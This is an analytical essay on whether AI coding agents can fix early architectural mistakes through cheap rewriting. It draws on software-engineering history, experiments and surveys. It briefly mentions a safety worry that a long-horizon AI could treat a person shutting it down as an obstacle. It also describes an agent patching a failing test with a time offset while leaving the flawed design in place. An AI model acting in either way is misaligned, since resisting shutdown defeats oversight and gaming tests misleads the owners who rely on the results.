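# Whether AI agents can repair early architectural mistakes by cheap large-scale refactoring

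## What it means for an early design mistake to be recoverable

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop, using the results of each step to choose the next. Writers disagree about how far ahead such an agent has to think. Lookahead means choosing a design by considering requirements and consequences that will only appear later. A reactive agent doesn't look ahead and responds only to present feedback, such as a failing test. Whether it can build large software that lasts depends heavily on what happens when one of its early choices turns out to be wrong.

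### The dispute

The case for foresight starts from the difficulty of long tasks. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) gave "novel large-scale engineering projects" as an example of work that AI systems then did badly. He argued that reaching a distant goal in an unpredictable world probably requires a system that keeps returning to that goal whatever gets in its way. He was concerned about safety, because such a system might treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

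A comment under Soares's post quotes his earlier remark that no chess program can list its moves before the game starts, because the tree of possible games is too large, so it has to compute afresh at each position. He did not claim that the system needs a complete plan in advance. Paul Christiano replied that Soares overstated the link between long tasks and wanting things. Another commenter asked why one could not simply query a system for the best next action at every point. That would still involve lookahead, because a system that picks each action by its expected effect on a result six months away has to think six months ahead each time.

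The bolder, reactive position in software is that an agent with quick feedback from running code can ignore distant consequences altogether. The best evidence for it is a C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes running 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a simple loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent coordinated the others. Each took a task, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, worked on it, merged its changes and stopped. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler in Rust that could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

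This is strong evidence that feedback can replace a great deal of project planning, but weaker evidence about design. Carlini himself had decided that the compiler should support several kinds of processor and use a particular internal representation of programs that makes later optimisation easier. He also had GCC, an established compiler, to supply known-good results. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and likened it to a competent textbook implementation (quoted in Willison 2026). The project therefore had clear requirements from the first day and a good design available in textbooks, and most software that has to grow has neither.

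*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming problems whose specifications change in stages, gives the example of an agent that has to write a command-line tool for searching source code. The first specification asks only for searches of Python files using exact text and regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text). The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third asks for searches by grammatical structure, which regular expressions cannot handle in general, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that hard-codes Python into the first version has to rewrite the tool repeatedly, which it could have avoided by starting with a replaceable parser. But the first specification does not penalise the shortcut, and a reactive agent has no other reason to avoid it.

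Some developers reply that rewriting now takes little effort. Steve Yegge (2025), in *Six New Tips for Better Coding With Agents*, argues that the old advice never to rewrite a working program from scratch no longer holds, because rewriting is now often easier and smarter than fixing. He expects to throw his own code away after about a year. Chad Fowler, in *The Phoenix Architecture*, also expects rewrites to become routine, with tests and evaluations defining what counts as correct. On this view, one more rewrite can fix a bad early choice, so foresight has very little value.

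Both men care more about design than the reply might suggest. Yegge also tells readers to spend at least 30 to 40 per cent of their time and money on code health, and to have agents look for duplicated systems and oversized files at least weekly. In *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (2026), Chad Fowler argues that cheap code makes architecture more important. Matt Webb, another writer whom Willison quotes, grants that an agent in a loop will eventually solve any problem, but he still wants architecture so that the answer comes quickly and in a form that other work can build on.

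The reply holds only if rewriting later takes less work than thinking ahead now. It also requires that the rewrite be possible, and people use "rewrite" to mean several different things.

### Architecture, and the ways of changing it

Software engineers have never agreed on what architecture is. Martin Fowler's *Who Needs an Architect?* (2003) gives two definitions from his correspondent Ralph Johnson. The first is the understanding of a system's design that its expert developers share. The second, which Brodwall excerpts in *Fowler on Architecture* (2003), is the set of decisions people wish they could get right early because they see them as hard to change. Fowler concluded, in a passage that Column 2's *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (2006) reproduces, that a good part of an architect's job is to reduce the amount of architecture by making irreversible decisions reversible.

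Architecture here means the decisions about a program's parts, their dependencies, its data model and its interfaces that much other code comes to rely on. In the code-search tool, the decision to treat a source file as plain text instead of a tree of grammatical parts is architectural because every kind of search builds on it. This definition leaves open how hard such a decision is to change, so that can be investigated. Johnson's second definition, that architecture is whatever is hard to change, describes well how engineers feel, but it would settle the dispute by definition. A decision that an agent could easily reverse would not count as architectural, so no architectural mistake could ever be easy to undo.

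The same tool can illustrate the other terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Changing the internal structure of code while keeping its observable behaviour | Splitting one long matching function into several short ones, with identical output |
| Port | A rewrite in another language or framework that keeps the old architecture | Translating the tool from Python to Rust with its text-based core intact |
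| Redesign | A change to the architecture itself, by stepwise refactoring or by a fresh rewrite | Replacing the text-based core with a parser that builds grammatical trees |
| Regression test | An automated check that behaviour which worked before still works | Repeating the old Python searches after adding JavaScript |
| Black-box test | A test that uses only a program's outside interface | Running the tool from the command line and comparing its output with the expected lines |

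A port can be impressive without fixing a design mistake. The Rust version of the tool would run faster but still couldn't search by grammar, because it would keep the original mistake. Unless a large agent-made rewrite changed the architecture, it doesn't show that bad architecture is now easy to fix.

The two kinds of test overlap, since a check on command-line output can also check old behaviour. But many regression tests call a program's internal functions directly, and those can fail after a redesign even when users would see no difference. Yegge had a similar problem. After a giant refactoring all his tests would break, his agents struggled to fix them, and he found it much faster to delete them all and have the agents write new ones. But deleting the old tests also removes a record of what the program used to do, which one would want for checking that the redesign had preserved that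 behaviour.

### A booking service for one clinic

Suppose an agent builds a booking service for a single clinic. It stores each appointment as a date and a local clock time, such as 09:00 on 3 March, with no time zone. All the staff and patients live in the same zone, the service does what the clinic asked for, and the tests pass. A year later, clinics in other zones join, and 09:00 on 3 March no longer identifies a single moment. By then, the code, the tests and the stored records are all based on the assumption that there is only one local time.

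An early design mistake need not come from a deliberate decision. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecture Without Architects* that coding agents pick frameworks and wire up integrations, often in seconds, and that almost no one reviews those choices as architecture. A smaller choice, such as the format of a time field, is even easier to miss.

Whether a design choice was a mistake when the agent made it depends on facts about the future that the agent may not have had. Edward Yang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator. Anyone who wanted a short script would be baffled to also receive an automated test suite and a crash reporter, yet leaving out the test suite would be negligent if the calculator were going out to users. The request is the same in both cases. Likewise, if the clinic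 had stayed on its own, the missing time zone might have caused only a little trouble when the clocks changed.

The clinic's agent could have avoided the problem without predicting anything. The documentation for Django, a widely used framework for building websites, recommends storing times in UTC, the world's reference time, even for a site that serves only one time zone. The main reason it gives is daylight saving, and an older version of the page warns programmers who work in local time to expect errors twice a year. An agent that followed this advice would also have been much better placed to handle clinics in other zones. Conventions like this one record what other programmers learned from their mistakes, so a model that knows them can get some of the benefit of lookahead without doing any. But they cover only mistakes that many people have already made, and the agent could not have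 learned from a manual that this particular clinic was about to join a chain.

### Four conditions for recovery

The clinic's mistake is recoverable only if the agent can notice it, find a better design, carry out the change within a budget, and preserve whatever users and stored data depend on. If the agent fails at any one of these, the clinics are left with a broken service. Cheap code generation most directly affects whether the agent can carry out the change within budget.

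An agent that works from feedback may find it hard to notice a design mistake, because a poor design can pass every test until a new requirement arrives. Even then, the first symptom may look like a small bug. An agent that sees one wrong appointment time could make the failing test pass by adding three hours for the new clinic, and leave the design unchanged. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier research, that passing tests reveals little about whether a change respects a project's design constraints.

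Agents also tend to repeat the patterns in existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a small web application and asked each to add a new function. They set up six choices in which either option would work, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to copy, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently used the other option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. They adopted a pattern 96 per cent of the time when three examples of it were in files for the same part of the application, but only 4 per cent of the time when the three examples were in files for a neighbouring part.

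Neither option in a pair was wrong, the choices were small, and the task description in those trials told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the results don't show that agents fail to recognize bad design. Many real projects give the same instruction, however, and in the clinic's repository following it would mean storing another clock time without a time zone. A written rule stating that the new choice took priority over the old code changed the agents' behavior most reliably. In a further test with two of the agents and two of the pairs, agents given such a rule produced working code of the desired kind in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 with only a code example and none without guidance. Agents can therefore depart from precedent easily enough once somebody has noticed that they should and written it down, as a researcher did in this experiment.

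Finding a better design takes more than knowing that the present one is bad. For the clinic, it is safer to store each appointment's local time with the name of the time zone, because appointments follow the clinic's local clock. UTC works for records of past events, but if a government changes its daylight-saving rules after a patient has booked, an appointment stored only in UTC will be an hour off. An agent that replaced the first mistake with plain UTC would have done a real redesign and passed its new tests, but left a smaller mistake for later. To choose well between the two designs, the agent has to consider what could still change, so the repair itself requires some lookahead.

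The budget has to cover changing the code, checking it, moving the data, and helping users adapt. Claims that rewriting is cheap are usually about changing the code. Willison makes a similar distinction in *Writing code is cheap now*. He writes that new code has become almost free, but that good code, which among other things has been confirmed to work and does not make future changes needlessly hard, still costs considerably more. An agent that can write a program also may not be able to restructure it. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026), by a team that maintains a coding model with more than 100,000 users, reports that frontier models perform unevenly across refactoring operations even when they are strong at programming tasks. Whether a mistake is recoverable also depends partly on the owner's budget. A hospital group could easily absorb a redesign that costs as much as Carlini's compiler,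 but the same expense might put a single clinic out of business.

Preservation is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. Near the end of Carlini's project, the agents began to break existing functions each time they added a new one, and he had to build stricter automatic checks to prevent this. Later, when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still often broke things that had worked. He at least had large public test suites and an established compiler to compare against. The clinic has only the agent's own tests, which contain the same assumption as the code. It also has a year of stored appointments, which rewriting the code does not change.

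## The reasoning for putting design off, and what it assumes

Even a careful designer can have good reason to leave some repairs for later. The clinic's agent, for example, could not have planned for a chain that nobody knew about. Owners also learn things from a working service that they would not have learned from a specification. If an agent can then write a second version cheaply, it seems sensible to wait and learn from the first what the second should be. Programmers worked out most of this argument decades before coding agents existed, and they attached conditions to it.

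### From the throwaway version to the flat cost curve

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, gave the advice its best-known form in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He observed that the first version of a new kind of system is usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use, and that its builders have to start again. He argued that even the best planning could not prevent this, so he told managers to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." They could choose only whether to deliver the throwaway version to customers. Delivering it bought time, but it made users miserable, distracted the builders during the redesign, and gave the product a bad name. Brooks therefore wanted builders to discard the first version before anyone relied on it. The clinic, by contrast, had used its booking service for a year before the mistake came to light.

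The chapter that proposes the throwaway version also recommends careful division into modules and precisely defined interfaces, so Brooks was not offering it as a substitute for design. The chapter also estimates that fixing one defect has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. Twenty years later he withdrew the slogan. In a passage quoted in the blog post *mythical man month planning for change* (2011), he wrote that its biggest mistake was to assume a waterfall project, in which a team finishes specifying and designing before it starts to build.

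Tim Bray, an experienced programmer, thought that building a first version to throw away might be the most important lesson in software. His *Build One to Throw Away* (2008) describes a small server for publishing to websites, less than 6,000 lines long, which stored its files in two parallel directory trees. A few months later, while adding a feature that touched most of the system, he realised that the two trees were complicating the code. He rewrote the server to use one tree and deleted hundreds of lines. Bray knew the publishing standard about as well as anyone, yet he doubted that any programmer could have predicted which layout would work better.

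Kent Beck made the economic argument as part of Extreme Programming (XP), a method he developed with several colleagues. In *Extreme Programming*, Beck (2000) recalls a professor who taught that a mistake costing $1 to fix while requirements were being collected would cost $100,000 to fix in production. Anyone who believes this should make every large decision as early as possible. Beck answered with a story about a life insurance system. One evening it occurred to him that its financial transactions had the wrong design. Each could split its credit or debit among several accounts, but he couldn't remember seeing one that did. A database query confirmed that none of the 300,000 transactions used the feature. He and a colleague changed the code behind the existing interface, ran 1,000 tests, and converted the stored transactions after the users had logged off, all in 45 minutes. Beck estimated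 that the correction would have taken five minutes two and a half years earlier. The delay had therefore made it take about ten times as long, whereas he would have expected a factor of thousands from the professor's figures.

Beck argued that if costs rise that slowly, a team should put off decisions until it has to make them, and put off the biggest ones longest. The team finishes its current work sooner, has less design to test and explain in the meantime, and knows more when it finally decides. Some of the needs it might have prepared for never arise.

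Beck's example was favourable because the mistake was unused flexibility. Every list of accounts had exactly one entry, so removing the lists lost no information. If even a few transactions had used several accounts, his conversion code, which kept only the first entry, would have destroyed financial records. Beck claimed only that a team can flatten the cost-of-change curve under certain conditions, and he noted that people had so far used XP on small and medium-sized business projects.

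Neither the professor nor Beck had good measurements. In *Design*, a chapter of their book on agile development, Shore and Warden (2021) write that they know of no good studies of how the cost of changing software varies over time. The chart that people usually cite as evidence of a steep rise instead shows the cost of fixing defects in successive phases of a project. Shore and Warden also quote Beck's first book on XP, where he accepts that if change is ruinously expensive, "you would be crazy to charge ahead without careful forethought".

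In *Is Design Dead?* (2000), Martin Fowler wrote that letting a design evolve ends in disaster for most teams, because they make a series of quick local decisions that each make the code harder to change. He argued that XP keeps code easy to change through testing, disciplined refactoring, and continuous integration, the practice of frequently merging and testing everyone's work. Critics who had postponed design without these practices had run into trouble. In *Evolutionary Design* (2002), an interview with Bill Venners, Fowler said that with these practices an evolving design works better than a planned one. But he also called himself a "cowardly XPer" and kept a little architecture at the start. He advised teams that expect a lot of data and many users to use a database from the first day.

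Shore, in *Continuous Design* (2004), reports adding several features of a kind that had looked too pervasive to add late, such as security checks or support for other languages. In one web application, two programmers took about four hours to add support for other languages, after researching the subject, because all input went through one place in the code and all output through another. In a second application, which repeated its output code in many places, a pair took about a week and a half to convert the output alone, roughly fifteen times as long. The team also knew the second application's framework less well, so the duplication may not explain the whole difference. Nobody had planned for other languages in the first application; the programmers had removed its duplication months earlier for unrelated reasons. Regular upkeep can therefore partly replace foresight, but it takes continual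 effort, which Shore describes as intensive, constant review of the design.

### What coding agents change

Willison points out that programmers acquired their planning habits when a few hundred lines of clean, tested code took a day or more to write. They designed and estimated to avoid wasting that time. His companion piece, *AI should help us produce better code*, lists repairs that are simple but slow: changing an interface used in dozens of places, renaming a badly named concept, merging duplicate functions, and splitting up a file of several thousand lines. Developers used to leave these alone because something else was always more urgent. Now they can have an agent attempt one in the background and discard the result if it is bad.

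In most of these examples the developer already knows what is wrong and how the code should look instead, and only has to do the work. Technical debt is the extra work later that results from a change made to meet an immediate need. Willison thinks some of the worst of it comes from poor choices at the planning step, such as picking a technology that turns out not to fit. He suggests avoiding those choices through better planning. An agent can build a simulation of a busy website from a single prompt, so a developer can test several technologies under load before choosing one.

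The bolder advice published for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is to throw away code that isn't useful, because the agent can build the next version before the end of the day. Developers would also discard unit tests, which check small internal pieces, but keep tests of outside behaviour, of properties that must always hold, and of performance under load. Any rewrite has to pass the tests they keep. Amazon has an interest in developers generating more code. Kiro's own examples are a one-day prototype and a product that gets close to launch before the team starts over. Brooks also wanted teams to discard code before launch.

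Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, recalls that an author might once have had a 300-page manuscript retyped every three to six months, and in between could hardly judge how handwritten corrections had affected its logic. Word processors removed that wait. He thought that cutting the time for a change tenfold alters how people approach a task, and he stressed that it frees them to explore radically different alternatives while a work is just taking form. When changes take less time, the first design is easier to get right as well as easier to replace.

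### What a second version can lose

The classic warning against rewriting is Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Netscape had decided to rewrite its web browser from scratch, and it went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed. Spolsky thought programmers want to rewrite code because reading it is harder than writing it. He explained that a two-page function that only displays a window looks like a mess because it is full of bug fixes. One line might be there for a computer without Internet Explorer, and another for a user who pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was two characters long, and a rewrite discards all the fixes.

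The three lost years are a much weaker objection if an agent can write the replacement in days, but the lost fixes matter as much as they did in 2000. Spolsky also doubted that the second attempt would be better, since a company rarely has the same programmers and so hasn't really gained experience. That doubt applies with some force to agents. Brooks expected builders to start again "smarting but smarter", and Bray understood the trouble with his two directory trees because he had struggled with them himself. An agent in a fresh session, like each of Carlini's, has only the code, tests and notes that earlier sessions left, so the second version may well repeat the mistake if nobody wrote the lesson down.

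Spolsky warned against throwing a whole program away, but he did not object to redesigning one. He said that one careful programmer could fix architectural problems by moving code and changing interfaces a step at a time, and that a team he worked with had spent several months doing this without introducing new bugs.

A developer who writes under the name Ayende applies the warning to agents in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*. Even if an agent wrote the old code, people have since reviewed it, users have tried it, and it has held up under real loads. New code has not been tested in any of these ways, so replacing the old code adds risk. Ayende cites Hyrum's Law, which says that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, including the order in which it lists items. He also reviews changes to a codebase of more than a million lines,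 and he finds that the difficulty grows much faster than the size of the change, because a reviewer has to understand how each changed part interacts with the rest. A second agent could do the reviewing, but he thinks somebody would still have to specify exactly what the system is supposed to do. If he is right, a complete rewrite is easier to produce than ever but is still the hardest kind of change to check.

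Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, asks whether a system could last for years while agents routinely replaced its code. He imagines a service that retries failed transactions in a particular way because someone added a safeguard after an incident, without documenting or testing it. Agents write a new version from the requirements and tests, and it meets them all but lacks the safeguard. The example is hypothetical, but Spolsky described the same kind of loss.

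Treude also reports one small trial of repeated replacement. Thomas Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, past decisions, public interface and tests. All three versions passed the 37 checks. But the records came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and someone has to keep them accurate. One module is not enough evidence to tell whether a large program would need records in the same proportion. Treude concludes that the published examples do not establish that repeated replacement is safe or economical.

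### When planning pays

Jim Highsmith compared planned design and refactoring to the two trays of a set of scales, an image that Fowler borrows. As changing software takes less work, a team can shift more of its design work from planned design to refactoring.

Let p be the chance that a program will need a redesign if nobody plans for the future, and q the chance if somebody does. Planning costs D, including any extra structure it adds to the code and any delay to the first release. R is the rework cost, meaning the whole budget for a redesign and not only the code. I is the extra cost of working on the bad design until the replacement arrives. Without planning, the expected cost is p(R + I). With planning, it is D + q(R + I). Planning is therefore cheaper when

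D < (p − q)(R + I)

The figures below are invented. In them, planning costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a redesign from 0.5 to 0.2, and I is zero.

| Invented case | R | Expected saving from planning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | $5,000 | $1,500 | Wait |
| Large program | $50,000 | $15,000 | Plan |
| Large program, with code editing ten times cheaper | $14,000 | $4,200 | Plan |
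| Large program, with code editing free | $10,000 | $3,000 | Plan |

For the large program, $40,000 of the $50,000 rework cost is code editing, and the other $10,000 goes to checking, data and users. Agents that make editing ten times cheaper would reduce the total to $14,000. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if rework costs less than about $6,700, so planning would still be better even if editing cost nothing. If the whole $50,000 were editing, the same agents would reduce it to $5,000, and waiting would be better. The dispute therefore depends a great deal on how much of a redesign's cost lies outside the code.

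Agents also lower D. If they help a developer compare designs for $200 instead of $2,000, planning is worthwhile even for the small program, where it saves an expected $1,500. If they cut the costs of planning and repair by the same factor, the better choice doesn't change. Cheap code favours waiting only if the cost of repair has fallen by a larger factor than the cost of planning.

Bray's experience is relevant to p and q. He was saying, in effect, that planning a new kind of program barely lowers the chance of a redesign, so it is almost never worth the effort. He made an exception for someone who has just built three driver-scheduling systems and is starting a fourth. Fowler similarly thought that a programmer who had already adapted several programs for other languages could judge whether to do that work early. A language model's training data covers a great many scheduling systems,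 so an agent building an ordinary kind of software may be more like someone on a fourth attempt than a first. A few minutes of planning might then lower q a good deal.

Planning can also make things worse. Fowler warned that flexibility built for one expected change gets in the way of every other kind, and the mistake Beck removed from the insurance system was flexibility that nobody had used. The owner then spends D and gets little or nothing for it.

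Setting I to zero in the invented figures favours waiting. In an informal experiment that Treude cites, Giles Edwards-Alexander had an agent make the same change before and after he refactored a 17,000-line file that agents had written. After the refactoring, the change took 83 per cent fewer input tokens, the units of text that a model reads and a developer pays for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bad design adds $50 to each of 60 changes before anyone replaces it. I is then $3,000, which raises the expected saving for the small program to $2,400 and makes planning the cheaper choice.

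Treating R as a fixed sum also biases the formula toward waiting, because the clinic's rework cost grows with every month of bookings and every clinic that joins. The formula also uses averages, so an owner who could not survive a $50,000 redesign might reasonably spend more than the calculated amount to avoid one.

### Whether rising costs can stand in for foresight

One objection to waiting is that it only postpones thinking about the future. The agent still has to decide when to redesign and what the new design should be, and both decisions appear to need lookahead. A redesign costs money now and helps only with changes that nobody has requested yet, so an agent that judges it worthwhile has already made a forecast.

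Beck's story gives the objection some support. He checked the design that evening because he suspected it was wrong, although no test had failed and no user had complained. Fowler likewise believed that a design evolves well only if somebody on the team is determined to keep its quality high, and he named the lack of that determination as a major reason for failure.

But a redesign can also start from present feedback. Bray began his when one new feature touched most of the system, and a reader asked in the comments what the trigger should be in general. One possible trigger is a rise in the effort that changes take. An agent, or a script that runs it, could record the tokens, time and failed attempts for each change. When the average has doubled, it could start several trial rewrites on separate branches, each with a different structure, and repeat the last ten changes on each. It would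 keep the rewrite that handled them with the least effort and delete the others, or delete them all if the existing code did better. Fowler mentions teams that did something similar by hand, trying out a future change on a throwaway branch to see how hard it would be. Those teams had to choose a future change to test, which the script avoids by repeating past ones.

An agent can decide when to stop waiting without forecasting future changes. It keeps a running total of the extra cost that the bad design has caused, and rewrites when the total reaches R. If the changes stop before then, it has spent less than a rewrite would have cost. If they continue, it has spent R on the extra work and R on the rewrite, which is twice what an agent with perfect foresight would have paid by redesigning at once. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who doesn't know how many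 more days she will ski and buys skis once she has spent their price on renting. For a program with a rework cost of $5,000, the agent would spend at most $5,000 more than it would have with perfect foresight. This limit fails if R grows while the agent waits, as it does for the clinic.

The agent also has to measure the extra cost correctly. Changes may get more expensive because the program has grown or because users are asking for harder things, and Fowler knew of no reliable metric for design quality. Edwards-Alexander avoided this problem by making the same change to the old and new structures. This method requires a rewrite before anyone knows whether the rewrite is worthwhile. That used to be prohibitively expensive but may now cost a few dollars for a small program, so this is the point in the argument where cheap code most helps the reactive position.

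The trial rewrites also have to differ from the original. Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy existing code, so an agent that starts from the old program may reproduce its architecture unless instructed to use a different one. Only black-box tests can evaluate the rewrites fairly.

Even with all this in place, testing designs against past changes can identify a good one only if future changes are similar. The clinic's last ten requests would all date from when it operated alone. Repeating them would give an agent no reason to store a time zone, and plain clock time would probably require the least work. Trial rewrites should work much better on duplicated or tangled code, which makes almost every change a little harder, so the problem shows up early. The missing time zone causes almost no extra work until another clinic joins, when all the work has to be done at once. The agent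 can react then, but its trial rewrites will have measured only the work of changing code, not the work of converting appointments while patients keep booking new ones.

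## What repository records show about the cost of structural change

The last section used an invented figure for the rework cost R. In a real program, R depends on how much of the code a changed decision affects, and that amount can grow faster than the code. Researchers have studied this using defect logs, version histories and surveys of programmers. Most of this evidence predates coding agents, so it reflects the cost of human work.

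### How a change spreads

One file depends on another if it uses something the other defines, such as a function or the layout of a record. When a file changes, any file that depends on it may have to change too, and then so may the files that depend on that one.

Suppose the clinic's booking service has six files. The patient and staff pages both use the booking rules, and the staff page also uses the reminders. The booking rules use the appointment store, and the reminders use both the store and a mail sender. Programmers would call this design layered because every dependency points downwards, from pages to rules to storage.

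Suppose an agent is changing the store to log times in the format that staff see. The staff page already has a function for this, so the agent has the store call it. This adds one line to the program, and the tests pass. But the staff page already depended on the store through the booking rules and the reminders, so the four now form a cycle, and a change to any of them can affect the other three. The table counts the files that a change can affect, including the changed file.

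| File that changes | Layered version | Version with the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Patient page | 1 | 1 |
| Staff page | 1 | 5 |
| Booking rules | 3 | 5 |
| Reminders | 2 | 5 |
| Appointment store | 5 | 5 |
| Mail sender | 3 | 6 |
| Total, out of a possible 36 | 15 (42%) | 27 (75%) |

An average change can reach 2.5 files in the layered version and 4.5 in the second version, although the two programs are almost the same length. Suppose the second version grows to twelve files and an average change can still reach 75 per cent of them, or nine files. If the larger program also needs twice as many changes, there are four times as many files to check over its life, for only twice as much code. If the six new files had instead formed a separate part with the same internal structure and no links to the old one, an average change could still reach only 4.5 files.

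These counts are upper limits. Most changes to the booking rules would not affect the pages, because the rules would keep the same interface. Beck's repair took only 45 minutes partly because he could work behind an existing interface. The clinic's time format isn't hidden behind one, since the store passes plain clock times to the files above it. In the table, a change to the store can affect five files in both versions. Layers limit the damage from a mistake near the top of a program much more than from one in the parts that everything else depends on.

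The cycle is easy to remove at first. If the agent moves the time function into a seventh file that both the store and the staff page use, the total falls to 21 of a possible 49, or 43 per cent. After a hundred such shortcuts, removing one may make no measurable difference, because the others still maintain the cycle. A reactive agent that kept only changes with an immediate benefit might never start removing them.

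Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs from the 1970s onward, stated as a law that a program in use becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. David Parnas argued in a 1994 paper on software aging that programs decay if nobody updates them, and also if the people who update them don't understand the original design.

### Boehm's curve, and a search for it

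The chart of steeply rising costs, which Shore and Warden thought people misread, comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. He drew on data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. On those projects the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. Boehm's curve for small projects was much flatter. One would expect such a difference if cost depends on how far a change can spread, though large projects also have more people to coordinate and more documents to correct.

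Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the effect back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. They could not check the original data points, which nobody had published. It was also unclear in some sources whether "cost" meant effort or money.

They also mention two large projects that bear on Beck's claim that a team can flatten the cost-of-change curve. In the first, 50 people used Extreme Programming for three years on a system of 500,000 lines, and participants reported that rework became expensive as the system grew. The second, studied by Walker Royce, was a million-line missile defence system on which the cost of late fixes rose only slowly. Design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Boehm attributed the slow rise to a development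 process that concentrated on removing architectural risk early.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had timed their own work and recorded when they introduced and removed each defect. A design error took a median of 11 minutes to fix in design review, 13 minutes in system testing and 14 in acceptance testing. The largest statistically significant increase was threefold, from 8 minutes to 24, for errors made in planning and found in unit testing.

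For ordinary defects this supports the reactive position, because fixing them late took little effort even before agents. But the projects were small, with a median of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. All of them used a method with regular reviews and a coach, developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. The records also stop at delivery, and about a quarter of the fixes only corrected documentation. More importantly, a team that put up with a poor architecture until the end would have logged no defect for it. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about the base architecture of a system such as an aircraft carrier may still be too expensive to reverse.

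### Tangled code in a commercial product

The percentage in the table above is propagation cost, a measure that Alan MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak devised. It is the number of direct and indirect links between files, divided by the number that could exist. Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, a doctoral thesis that MacCormack supervised, illustrates it with a tidy program of twelve files. Two careless additions raise the number of direct links from 47 to 49, out of a possible 144. A reviewer who saw only the two new lines could easily approve them, but they raise propagation cost from 56 to 100 per cent.

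Sturtevant applied the measure to eight releases of a successful firm's product. The parts he studied were written mostly in C and C++. He classed a file as core if it depended on many other files and many others depended on it, directly or indirectly. Core files often belong to large dependency cycles. He classed files with few links in either direction as peripheral. MacCormack had found this kind of division in about 80 per cent of the systems he examined.

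Sturtevant estimated that programmers fixed 3.4 times as many bugs in a typical core file as in a peripheral one, after adjusting for the file's size, age, other changes and the complexity of its individual functions. Complicated functions had a separate effect of roughly similar size. The estimated number of bug fixes was about eight times as high in a core file with heavily branching functions as in a peripheral file with simple ones.

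Sturtevant also followed 178 developers and compared each one's output across releases, so that differences in skill between people would not distort the result. He concluded that differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50 per cent drop in productivity and a tenfold rise in staff turnover. He measured productivity in lines of code, which is a weakness because a programmer who spends a week finding the right three lines in a difficult file looks unproductive, even if those lines were worth the time. Core files may also do the hardest jobs in the product and would then attract more bugs however well they were arranged, and one firm's records cannot separate that effect from the effect of architecture.

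The turnover figure doesn't apply to agents, but some of the productivity loss probably does. An agent has to read the files that its change might affect, and in Edwards-Alexander's small trial the same change took far fewer tokens after a refactoring. These tokens count toward I in the last section's formula, the extra cost of working on a bad design. That cost could add up quickly at Sturtevant's firm, where about three quarters of the sampled developers' activity was in core files. A higher I makes postponing a redesign less attractive, but it also makes a cheap redesign more valuable when it comes.

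### What large refactorings cost people

The most direct figures for R come from *Industry Experiences with Large-Scale Refactoring* (Ivers, Nord and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 107 people, most with at least ten years in the software industry. It defines a large-scale refactoring as one that changes a codebase pervasively or restructures a substantial part of it, for example more than 10,000 lines, without adding functionality. This definition covers many of the changes that count as redesigns here.

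Of the respondents, 82 per cent had taken part in at least one large-scale refactoring. They put the average effort at more than 1,500 staff days, or nearly seven years of work for one person. The estimates ran from two days to 20,000, so a few very large projects probably pull the average up. Four fifths of those who had done such a refactoring said it achieved its goals. More than half of the systems had been through several such refactorings. Organisations that could pay for the work could therefore often recover from architectural mistakes before agents existed.

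How many of the 1,500 days an agent would save depends on how people spent them. Ivers and colleagues asked which activities took the most time and which were the most challenging.

| Activity | Among the most time-consuming | Among the most challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where changes are needed | 46% | 50% |
| Choosing what changes to make | 48% | 50% |
| Implementing the changes | 59% | 44% |

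More respondents named implementation as time-consuming than named either finding or choosing the changes, so faster coding would have helped many of them. But those two activities also took a lot of time, and respondents found them slightly harder. One respondent said of tools that automate simple edits that "typing time isn't the problem". These percentages count people, not hours, so we can't use them to calculate how long a refactoring would take if the editing took no time.

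Respondents described the difficulty rather differently in the survey's open questions. When they explained what had made the work hard, 34 per cent blamed the poor quality of the existing code, 26 per cent blamed the difficulty of understanding it, and only 6 per cent mentioned choosing the right changes. A lack of tests and the need to persuade managers and colleagues each came up in 19 per cent of answers. An agent can read unfamiliar code much faster than a person and can write missing tests, so it might reduce several of these difficulties as well as the typing, but it can do less about a manager who wants new features first.

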